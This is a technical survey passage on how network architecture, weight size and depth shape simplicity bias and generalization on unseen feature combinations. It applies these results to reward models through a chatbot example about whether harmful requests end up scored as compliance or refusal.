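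One can follow this layer by layer. Let c be the similarity of two inputs, meaning their kernel value divided by the value for an input with itself. For Boolean inputs it starts at x·y/d. Without bias terms, a wide layer of ReLUs changes the similarity from c to

(√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c) / π,

and a wide layer of erf units changes it to

arcsin(s·c) / arcsin(s),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the weight variance. At a variance of 4 it is 0.89 in the first layer and settles at about 0.83. The following table applies these formulas to seven-bit inputs.

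| Hidden layers | ReLU, inputs differing in one feature | ReLU, opposite inputs | erf, inputs differing in one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

After 32 ReLU layers, the output layer receives almost the same values even for opposite inputs, so a random network gives them nearly the same output. After 32 erf layers with these weights, it receives values that look unrelated for two inputs that differ in one feature, so the network's output on one barely helps predict its output on the other. Physicists call the first case "ordered" and the second "chaotic". Erf and tanh networks can be in either regime, depending on the weights. Mingard and colleagues attribute the lack of bias in Yang and Salman's networks to settings deep in the chaotic regime, and think ReLU networks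 most likely can't reach that regime.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the weight variance doesn't affect the similarity, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An erf unit is almost linear for small inputs and acts like a switch for large ones, so the size of the weights determines how nonlinear an erf network is.

Weight variance can greatly change learning speeds. In the three-bit exponential network from the previous section, where the variance was 1, x₁x₂x₃ took nearly ten times as long to learn as x₁. With variance v, each additional feature multiplies the eigenvalue by tanh(v/3), so the three-way product takes about 145 times as long as a single feature at v = 1/4, but only 1.3 times as long at v = 4.

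However, learning all the terms at the same speed does not help when examples are scarce. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the learnability budget from the previous section spreads evenly over all 2ᵈ terms, and the network can only guess on new inputs.

### Depth

Adding layers to a network can either weaken or strengthen its bias towards simple functions. Yang and Salman measured each degree's share of the total variance, which is μₖ times the number of terms of degree k, divided by the sum of this product over all degrees. They calculated these shares for 128 features, networks of 1 to 128 hidden layers and degrees up to 8. For ReLU networks, the depth that gives degree k its largest share increases with k. The same is true of erf networks when odd and even degrees are considered separately. Adding layers beyond that depth reduces the share.

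When there are many features, the share of degree k is the coefficient of cᵏ in the power series of the ReLU formula. Adding a second layer means applying the formula to its own result. The table below gives the resulting shares for networks with no bias terms and frozen hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0% | 1.3% |
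| 2 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Degree-2 terms have their largest share with one layer, degree-3 terms with three, and degree-4 terms with four. The constant term's share grows with every layer, consistent with the theorem of Mingard and colleagues. Adding layers first builds higher-degree terms out of lower-degree ones, but then, as all inputs become similar, the constant term dominates.

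The zero for degree 3 is exact. A ReLU with input h outputs h/2 + |h|/2. The first term is linear in the features, and the second stays the same when all the features change sign. One layer of ReLUs without bias terms therefore can't represent x₁x₂x₃, which changes sign with the features but isn't linear. It can represent x₁x₂, while an erf network without bias terms can represent x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁x₂.

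To check the prediction in trained networks, Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks of various depths on polynomials of various degrees. The best depth increased with the degree, although for the higher degrees the error was large at every depth. There was also a best depth for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A larger share generally went with a lower error, but the relationship was loose and differed between degrees, so the shares can't be used to predict test error precisely.

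### Other components

The pattern seen with Boolean functions also appears with continuous inputs and more modern architectures. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and evaluated each on a grid of points. They measured the complexity of the resulting functions by the frequencies of the sine waves that compose them, the order of the polynomials that compose them, and their compressibility. The three measures agreed closely. The table summarises how each network component changed the complexity.

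| Component | Effect on the complexity of a random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (variants of ReLU) | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Very low complexity at any depth |
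| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and variance | Weight size no longer matters |
| Gating, which multiplies two internal signals | Higher complexity, even with ReLUs |
| Number of units per layer | None |
| Size of bias terms | None |

The last row seems to contradict the finding that large bias terms make a perceptron more likely to be constant. This is probably because the frequency measure leaves out the constant term. A large constant makes a yes/no output the same everywhere, but it doesn't make the remaining variation smoother.

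One control network had random weights that gave every frequency the same strength. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs because it had no bias toward any frequency.

Transformers combine layer normalisation and residual connections, from one end of the table, with attention, which multiplies internal signals, from the other. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 with random weights. The sequences were fairly simple on average. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLUs made them simpler, and using tanh or sine units made them more complex, consistent with the experiments on smaller networks.

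These differences persist after training. In one test, the network had to add several integers, divide the sum by M, and decide whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more quickly as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for smaller M.

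Another test more closely resembles the choice between x₃ and x₁x₂ in the chatbot example. Each input showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on colour, the simpler cue, whereas networks with a moderate preference for complexity used the digit most. With a stronger preference, accuracy on the digit fell again.

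A network's initial complexity may not determine the complexity of what it learns, though. When the team started a ReLU-type network from weights that computed a complex function, training produced a function that was not complex. They conclude that the architecture makes complex functions rare everywhere in weight space, both where training starts and where it ends.

### Learned activation functions

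If ReLUs bias networks towards simple functions, a different activation function might suit some tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for one. They described the activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with the current activation function. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on data held out from the inner loop.

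For classifying images, the search gained almost nothing. When it started from a ReLU, it ended at a curve much like the GELU, which was already in wide use. This suggests that trial and error had led the field to activation functions that suit image classification. It doesn't follow that they suit everything, and the researchers found four kinds of task where they don't:

- When the network had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy fell, and learned activation functions recovered part of the loss. The networks that did better also computed more complex functions.
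- On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, because they allowed the output to change abruptly when an input crossed a threshold.
- On addition with remainders, a network with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as a ReLU network.
- Collages of a digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the training label, allowed a choice of cue. A ReLU network used only the digit and scored no better than chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function steered the network towards the photograph, and another towards the digit.

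A reward model also outputs a number, and it often faces several cues that predict the same label, so the first and last results are the most relevant here, though neither experiment involved comparisons. To find an activation function that favours the photograph in the collages, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Someone who has such images already knows which cue is right and can train on that data. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the simple cue.

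The results did carry over between related tasks. An activation function learned on 22 arithmetic-like tasks at once gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs.

### Weighing the bias against the data

A preference for simple functions decides nothing by itself, because the training data rule out most simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, combined the two using Bayes' rule. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f. If f gives the wrong label on a fraction ε of all inputs, it fits m randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability of ending up with f after training is then roughly proportional to

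P(f) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The researchers tested this on seven-bit functions with ten-layer tanh networks, because they could vary the bias of these networks by changing the initial weights. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the bias resembled that of ReLU networks. When the standard deviation was 8, the bias was much weaker. They trained each network from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. For simple targets, the networks with smaller initial weights made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

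Whether random networks favor simple functions depends on how quickly the prior falls with complexity compared with how quickly the number of functions grows. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. This is roughly what happened with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that random networks nearly always computed one of them.

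The formula predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for both weight sizes and several targets and training-set sizes. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers grouped functions by complexity and used only the few most accurate in each group. The calculation is infeasible for real images, but networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also made more errors when their initial weights were larger.

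The formula shows roughly how much data it takes to overcome a simplicity bias. Suppose a spurious rule is simpler than the intended one by 20 units of K, so its prior is about a million (2²⁰) times as large. If the two rules disagree on 10% of inputs, the intended rule becomes more probable after 132 examples, since 0.9¹³² is about one in a million. If they disagree on only 1% of inputs, it takes 1,380 examples. If they never disagree on the kind of data the developers collect, as with the benign requests in the chatbot example, no number of examples is enough.

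### Initial weights during training

The size of the initial weights also determines whether the network learns new features during training or keeps the ones it started with. The simplest example is a network that multiplies a feature by two weights, a and b, where the correct product ab is 1. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so a² − b² stays constant when the steps are small. The neural tangent kernel, which sets the learning speed, is proportional to a² + b².

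Let b start at 0. If a starts at 10, b only has to grow to about 0.1. Then a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02, so the kernel hardly changes. If a starts at 0.1, both weights have to grow to about 1, and the kernel increases 200-fold. With large initial weights, a tiny relative change is enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. The eigenvalue calculations are accurate in this regime. With small initial weights, training has to change the features.

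In the equations of Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, learning x₁ speeds up the learning of x₁x₂ when a₁, the strength of the x₁ feature, starts small. If learning x₁ raises a₁ from 0.1 to 1, the network's output layer then learns x₁x₂ 100 times as fast. If a₁ is already 10, learning x₁ barely changes it, so the output layer learns x₁x₂ at about the same speed as before. A network with large initial weights therefore loses the advantage that feature learning gives on a target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

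In the chatbot example, an early preference for the unwanted rule x₁, complying with everything, is therefore partly useful. In a network that learns features, it strengthens a feature that x₁x₂ also needs. But the network can benefit from this only if the comparisons include harmful requests.

Large initial weights also make the final scores depend more on the random seed. In the near-linear regime, the trained network's output is its initial random output plus a correction that depends on the training examples. On an input unlike any of those examples, the correction is small, so the initial random output largely remains, and larger initial weights make that output larger.

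This effect is distinct from the one on random functions. For example, doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms leaves its initial yes/no function unchanged, because the output only grows by a constant factor, but the doubled network will change its features less during training. Measurements on untrained networks can't detect this difference, so Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to add biases that their calculation leaves out. Reward models add a further complication because most of their initial weights come from pretraining and aren't random.

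### Scores far from the training data

The activation function also determines what happens when a feature takes values well beyond those in the training data, which is possible for the length of an answer but not for a Boolean feature. This matters because training a language model against a reward model pushes it towards outputs with unusually high scores. In their 2018 proposal for reward modelling, Leike and colleagues warned that networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU generalise linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward would go to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs.

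A ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the origin in any fixed direction v. If the input is t·v, each first-layer ReLU receives t times a constant, plus a bias term. Once t is large enough, the sign of this sum stops changing, so the unit either always outputs zero or is linear in t. The next layer then receives inputs that are linear in t, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of two-layer ReLU networks trained in the near-linear regime approaches a straight line quickly. In its experiments, networks became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data.

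Suppose a reward model of this kind was trained on answers of up to 500 words, and near that limit its score rises by 0.01 per word because the longer answers were more thorough. If the score keeps rising at that rate, an answer of 5,000 words scores 45 points more than one of 500. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers the shorter answer is then about 3 in 10²⁰. But no training comparison included an answer that long, and an actual judge might well prefer the shorter one.

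Other activation functions extrapolate differently, and a single unit can be a poor guide to the whole network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other. The output of networks that multiply internal signals can grow faster than linearly. According to *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022), the output of one such family follows a polynomial in the distance, whose degree can be as high as the network's. If a network's last hidden layer consists of tanh units, its output can't be larger than the sum of the absolute values of its output weights and bias.

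Layer normalisation sets a similar ceiling in many Transformers. GPT-2, for example, normalises its internal representation just before the output layer. In the smallest version, this is a vector of 768 entries with mean 0 and variance 1 before a learned rescaling, so its length is always √768, or about 28. If a linear layer turns the rescaled vector into a score, the score can't exceed a fixed limit. The warning about infinite rewards therefore doesn't literally apply to a reward model built this way, but its score for a 5,000-word answer can still be far too high.

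## What networks predict for combinations of features they have not seen

A yes/no feature can't go outside its range, but familiar features can occur in combinations that the training data never contained. For example, a reward model trained only on benign requests will eventually have to score a refusal of a harmful one. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an extreme form of this problem, which they call generalization on the unseen. They leave one part of the input space out of training and train the network on all the other inputs until it fits them. Its behavior on the missing part then depends only on its inductive bias.

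Suppose the chatbot's developers fix their length problem by collecting long and short answers of both kinds, but still use only benign requests. The feature x₂ is then frozen at +1. The length rules x₃ and x₂x₃ no longer fit the data, but x₁ and x₁x₂ both do, because they are equal whenever x₂ = +1. So does any mixture

(1 − α) · x₁ + α · x₁x₂.

Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. On a harmful request, where x₂ = −1, the mixture gives a compliant answer the score 1 − 2α and a refusal the score 2α − 1. The network therefore scores compliance higher if α is below 1/2 and refusal higher if α is above 1/2.

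### The minimum-degree interpolator

An interpolator is a function that fits all the training data exactly. Abbe and colleagues rank interpolators by their degree profile, which lists a function's total squared Walsh weight at each degree, starting from the highest. For majority of three, the profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the one with the smaller number at the first position where they differ comes first. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one whose profile comes first.

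The mixture above has the profile (0, α², (1 − α)², 0). The second entry is smallest when α = 0, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁. A network that learns this interpolator will give compliance the higher score on harmful requests too.

There is always exactly one minimum-degree interpolator, because averaging two different interpolators with the same profile would produce an interpolator with a lower profile. The rule therefore makes a definite prediction even for the original chatbot data, which contained only a long compliant answer and a short refusal. If their scores are +1 and −1, the minimum-degree interpolator is (x₁ + x₃)/2. It rewards compliance and length equally, so it gives a short compliant answer and a long refusal the same score.

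The predicted scores can also be extreme. Suppose the training data include harmful requests but no refusals of them, and the labels follow x₁x₂. The network sees +1 for complying with a benign request and −1 both for refusing one and for complying with a harmful one. The minimum-degree interpolator is

x₁ + x₂ − 1,

which matches all three labels. It gives the refusal of a harmful request −3, where the intended score is +1.

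This happens because a low-degree rule adds up effects that the intended rule combines differently. Abbe and colleagues prove more generally that if the training data contain every input with at most r features at −1, and no others, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them. Suppose −1 marks a flaw and no training answer has more than one flaw. The minimum-degree interpolator then subtracts a fixed amount for each flaw, regardless of how the flaws interact in the intended rule.

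### Which networks provably follow the rule

The main theorem concerns random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay frozen. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the interpolator with the smallest output weights. In a very wide network, this is the interpolator that minimises

sum over all terms of (weight of the term)² / μₖ,

where μₖ is the eigenvalue for the term's degree. Terms with small eigenvalues are expensive, so the network avoids them where it can. For the mixture of x₁ and x₁x₂, the sum is (1 − α)²/μ₁ + α²/μ₂, which is smallest at

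α = μ₂ / (μ₁ + μ₂).

In the three-bit exponential network from earlier, μ₁ is 0.379 and μ₂ is 0.122, so α is about 0.24. Complying with a harmful request scores 0.51 and refusing scores −0.51, so compliance wins by about half the margin it has on benign requests. With 100 features, μ₂ is about a hundredth of μ₁, and α falls to about 0.01. The theorem therefore holds in the limit of many features, for targets that depend on a fixed number of them.

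The rule also requires an activation function that represents all the relevant degrees strongly enough. ReLUs represent odd degrees above 1 only weakly. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₀ frozen at +1. The ReLU model replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as the rule predicts. But it gave equal weight to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅, although x₃x₄x₅ has lower degree. A model with a polynomial activation function followed the rule for both terms.

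Their other proofs cover linear networks with one frozen feature. Here the rule is only that the network should use a constant instead of the frozen feature. As the initial weights shrink towards zero, this happens in networks that give each feature its own chain of weights and, under a condition on the initial weights, in two-layer fully connected networks. Whether it also happens in deeper fully connected networks is unproven, though they conjecture that it does. None of the proofs covers transformers.

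### Experiments with transformers

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 15 features, using every input outside the missing part. When the target was the product of two features and the missing inputs had both at −1, the model learned a function very close to the sum of the two features minus 1. Another target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring features, with the 15 features arranged in a circle. The missing inputs had the first three features all at −1. On these inputs the first product is −1, but its minimum-degree replacement is 7. This error of 8 on an eighth of the inputs gives a mean squared error of 8 over all inputs, and the measured error was 8.14. The model had seen the other 14 products at all their values, but it did not extend the pattern to the first.

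In these transformers, each position could attend to the whole input. Language models, and therefore most reward models, use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained causal models on the product of two features out of 16, with one of the two frozen at +1. This is the chatbot problem with more irrelevant features. They trained models with and without positional embeddings, which encode each feature's position in the input. The table gives the average leakage over ten runs.

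| Positions of the two features | Frozen position | α without positional embeddings | α with positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

In the chatbot example, a leakage of 0.55 would be just enough for the network to score refusal above compliance on harmful requests. With positional embeddings, which are closer to common practice, the leakage never exceeds 0.17. Compliance would still score higher on harmful requests, by at least 66% of its margin on benign ones. However, these networks were trained on a target value for each input, not on comparisons.

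Fully connected networks leaked more than the transformer with full attention, and higher learning rates increased the leakage. But on the product of two features, α stayed below 1/2 at every learning rate where the network could be trained.

The minimum-degree rule also weakens when there are few irrelevant features. When the input contained only the four features being multiplied, one of them frozen, the transformer recovered almost the whole product. Adding a few irrelevant features restored the rule. Text has many irrelevant features, so in this respect a reward model is probably closer to the cases where the rule holds.

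A newer replication, *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), found the same result on the simplest task and a less clear one on another. A standard transformer trained on the product of two features was 100% accurate on the inputs it had seen and 0% accurate on the missing ones in all five runs. On majority of three, it averaged 60% on the missing inputs, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. In Abbe and colleagues' version of the majority task, the minimum-degree interpolator has the right sign on half of the missing inputs, so 60% is close to the prediction, but the spread suggests that different runs learned different functions.

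Ma and colleagues also show that the bias depends on the architecture. They added a learnable mask to the attention layers, initially set to favour the interactions each task needs, and accuracy on the missing inputs rose to 100% on both tasks. When they instead put the same pattern in the initial attention weights, accuracy on the two-feature product stayed at 0%, because training tended to erase the pattern.

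### Short programs as a rival measure

On some tasks, transformers generalise correctly where the minimum-degree rule predicts they should fail. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 20 bits, each 0 or 1. The target is their conjunction, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. Half of the training inputs were all ones, and the others had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, the single 0 was among the last five.

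A minimum-degree interpolator never depends on a bit that was constant in training, because replacing the bit with its constant value would lower the degree profile. It would therefore ignore the last five bits and output 1 for every test input, which is correct for half of them, whereas the transformer got all of them right.

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by how easily a transformer can carry out the computation. They describe such computations in RASP-L, a small programming language without loops or branches. A RASP-L program can apply the same function at every position, or, for each position, combine the values at earlier positions that meet some condition. Each line of a program translates into at most one transformer layer. They propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

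Computing the conjunction takes one line, which looks for a 0 anywhere in the input. Ignoring the last five bits would take an additional instruction without improving the fit. Fully connected networks have no such search operation, and they did not generalise this way.

Most of the support for the proposal comes from tests on inputs longer than those in training. Transformers trained to count from one number to another, on sequences of up to 60 numbers, were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150. Transformers also did well on longer inputs when sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a list without repeats, all of which have short programs. Parity has no short program, and the models did no better than chance on inputs at least five bits longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues then changed the parity task so that the model wrote down the running result after each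 1, which makes a short program possible. Every model trained on up to 40 bits in this format was perfect on 50 bits.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the conjunction task is a boundary case because all 20 bits matter. This is consistent with their own experiment on the product of four features. The conjunction task also uses the same symbol for 0 in every bit, whereas a reward model that has to penalise any flaw in an answer faces flaws that look very different from each other. A search for "any flaw" is a short program only if the network already represents the flaws in a similar way.

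For the chatbot with x₂ frozen, the two measures agree, because copying x₁ takes a shorter program than comparing x₁ with x₂. Where they disagree, the short-program account is harder to use. Zhou and colleagues think that finding the shortest program for a given dataset is probably infeasible, and RASP-L is poorly suited to numerical algorithms such as linear regression. The minimum-degree interpolator, by contrast, can be calculated from the data.

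### Features with more than two values

Many features of an answer come in grades. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, test the rule on such features and find that it often fails. They trained a transformer on 15 features with the values −1, 0 and 1. The target was x₁x₂, and in every training input at least one of these two features was 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead came very close to a polynomial of degree 4:

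(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²) / 2.

This equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ on all nine combinations of values. For example, at (−1, 0) it is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. Taking a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L, so the result fits the short-program account much better than the degree account.

The difference would affect a reward model's scores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ grade two qualities of an answer, and every training answer has the top grade in at least one of them. A model that learned the minimum of x₁ and x₂ would score an answer by its weaker quality, so an answer with the bottom grade in both would get −1. A minimum-degree model would subtract the shortfalls in both qualities from the top score, so the same answer would get −3.

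Pushkin and colleagues used a higher learning rate and trained for longer than Abbe and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. At the lower rate, the transformer had not settled after six million steps, but the weight on x₁x₂ was growing and seemed likely to become the largest. The transformer did learn the minimum-degree solution in another test, with five possible values, a constant target and one feature frozen at 1.

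The theorem for random features also fails when inputs can take three or more values. With yes/no inputs, the coefficients of different Walsh terms are uncorrelated across the random hidden units, so each term adds separately to the total size of the output weights. With three or more values, powers such as x² overlap with the constant, and a mixture of terms can require smaller output weights than the term of lowest degree. Pushkin and colleagues prove that a random features model with the activation function (1 + h)² can learn 0.4x₁ + 0.6 when the target is the constant 1 and x₁ is frozen at 1. In their experiments, sigmoid units still gave almost exactly the constant.

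They also found that the rule holds for random features if either the random hidden weights are very small or the possible values are represented as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the two-point case. The internal features of a trained language model are real numbers and satisfy neither condition in general, so the theorem for Boolean inputs doesn't automatically apply to them.

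### Sensitivity

A third measure of simplicity is how easily the output changes. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of features that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The average sensitivity is 1 for a single feature and d for the product of all d features, which is the maximum, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes.

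The average sensitivity of a function with the values +1 and −1 equals the average degree of its Walsh terms, with each term counted in proportion to its squared weight. For majority of three, this gives 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. Counting gives the same result, since six of the eight inputs have sensitivity 2 and the other two have sensitivity 0. The majority of an odd number d of features has degree d, but its average sensitivity grows only like the square root of d.

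*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) applied this measure to transformers and found them more biased towards functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. A function that depends on only k features has a sensitivity of at most k, so this bias suits rules that use few features. The bias helps less reliably when the features contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean functions from such features, and transformers learned only some.

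*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the difficulty of high-degree functions to the shape of the training loss. A transformer needs larger weights to compute such a function, and the loss is more sharply curved around those weights, so small changes to them raise it more.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole distribution of sensitivities across inputs, not just the average. It proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many inputs of low sensitivity. The weights that compute functions with no input of sensitivity 0 occupy zero volume in the space of weights, so random initialization will practically never produce such a function.

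This reverses the ranking by degree in one case. The function that copies the first bit has degree 1 and an average sensitivity of 1, but its sensitivity is 1 at every input, so the theorem excludes it, along with parity. Majority has a high degree and a higher average sensitivity, but most of its inputs aren't close to a tie, so flipping one bit of them doesn't change the output. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude majority, and transformers learned it reliably in experiments.

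The result concerns a transformer of fixed size that must give confident answers on inputs of every length. It doesn't rule out copying one feature out of 15, which transformers do easily. The requirement is also very strict. Practical transformers add a small number in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, and Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this addition, a transformer of this kind can't meet the requirement for any non-constant function. Still, the result suggests that in long answers a property that shows in many words, such as politeness, may be easier to learn than one that depends on a single word, such as "not".

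### Degree depends on the building blocks

So far, degree has referred to products of the input features, but a network may build its functions from other building blocks. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several simplified architectures learn minimum-degree interpolators relative to different sets of building blocks. One is a simplified attention layer that learns embeddings for absolute positions. If the later positions never vary in training, this layer learns no interactions among them. A layer with one weight for each distance between positions can apply what it learned at early positions to later ones.

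A network can also learn better building blocks. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) considers inputs that are a scrambled version of some hidden yes/no variables. It assumes that training minimises the total degree of all the functions that the network composes. For a single task, recovering the hidden variables first then never gives a lower total degree than computing the answer directly from the inputs. With many tasks, the network can reuse the recovered variables. If simple tasks are common enough, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers every hidden variable, up to its sign and the order of the variables. The paper proves that on some tasks with missing inputs, this solution makes no errors, while every direct minimum-degree solution has a mean squared error above 1.

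The chatbot example shows how much the prediction can depend on the features the network already has. Suppose one of them is z, which is +1 when an answer responds appropriately to the request, so that z = x₁x₂. With z as a feature, the intended rule has degree 1, the same as x₁. If all the training requests are benign, z and x₁ always agree, and the minimum-degree interpolator is (x₁ + z)/2. On a harmful request, x₁ and z have opposite signs, so compliance and refusal both score 0, whereas without z compliance would score higher.

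## How learning from comparisons differs from learning from labels

The theorems in the previous sections assume the network is given a target value for each input, which comparisons don't provide. The eigenvalues still matter, but they act on differences between scores, and what the network can learn also depends on how the two outputs in each pair differ.

### A kernel for pairs

Suppose the network trains on a comparison in which a′ beats b′. The loss depends only on the gap r(a′) − r(b′), so gradient descent changes the weights by

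change in weights = η · p · (∇r(a′) − ∇r(b′)),

where p is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice. This step also changes the gap between any other two outputs a and b, by approximately

change in r(a) − r(b) = η · p · [K(a, a′) − K(a, b′) − K(b, a′) + K(b, b′)].

The expression in brackets is a kernel on pairs. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dueling kernel" and credits it to *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024). *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) builds the same kernel from a neural network's features.

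To find its eigenvalues, let χ be a Walsh term of degree k, with k at least 1, and draw a′ and b′ independently and uniformly from all inputs. Then average the pair kernel times χ(a′) − χ(b′). Multiplying out gives eight products. Four of them, such as K(a, a′)χ(b′), pair a kernel value with the term at the other output, and they average to zero because χ is +1 as often as −1. The remaining four each contribute μₖχ(a) or −μₖχ(b), so the total is

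2μₖ · (χ(a) − χ(b)).

Every non-constant term therefore has twice its old eigenvalue, so the order of these terms doesn't change. The constant term has eigenvalue 0 because it cancels. The other eigenvalues double because each comparison contains two outputs. Kayal and colleagues attribute this doubling, for kernels in general, to Pásztor and colleagues.

In real data the two answers share a prompt. The same calculation gives 2μₖ for every term that includes an answer feature, as long as those features vary independently between the two answers. Terms made only of prompt features, such as x₂ in the chatbot example, cancel, as the constant does.

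### Which terms a comparison reveals

Pairs of answers often differ in a more systematic way. Let D be the set of features on which a and b differ, and let χ be the product of the features in a set S. Going from a to b reverses the sign of χ once for each feature that S and D share. So

χ(a) − χ(b) = 2χ(a) if S and D share an odd number of features, and 0 otherwise.

We call a term visible in a comparison if this difference isn't zero. The rule and the calculations below that build on it are our own elementary derivations, not published theorems.

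In the chatbot example, D contains compliance and length. The visible terms are x₁, x₃, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, the same four that remained in the first section's formula for the gap. The term x₁x₃ is invisible because it changes sign twice. In general, exactly half of the 2ᵈ terms are visible in any comparison between two different outputs. If the outputs differ in a single feature, the visible terms are those that contain it, and if they differ in every feature, the visible terms are those of odd degree.

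Visibility also affects learning speed. Let q be the share of comparisons in which a term is visible. If a is uniform and D is random but independent of a, the averaging argument gives the term an eigenvalue of 4qμₖ. For independent pairs q is 1/2, which gives the doubling. Suppose instead that developers make each pair by taking an answer and changing one feature at random. A term of degree k is then visible in a share k/d of the comparisons. For the three-bit exponential network from earlier, the eigenvalues become:

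| Degree | Labels | Independent pairs | Single edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.757 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.244 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.157 |

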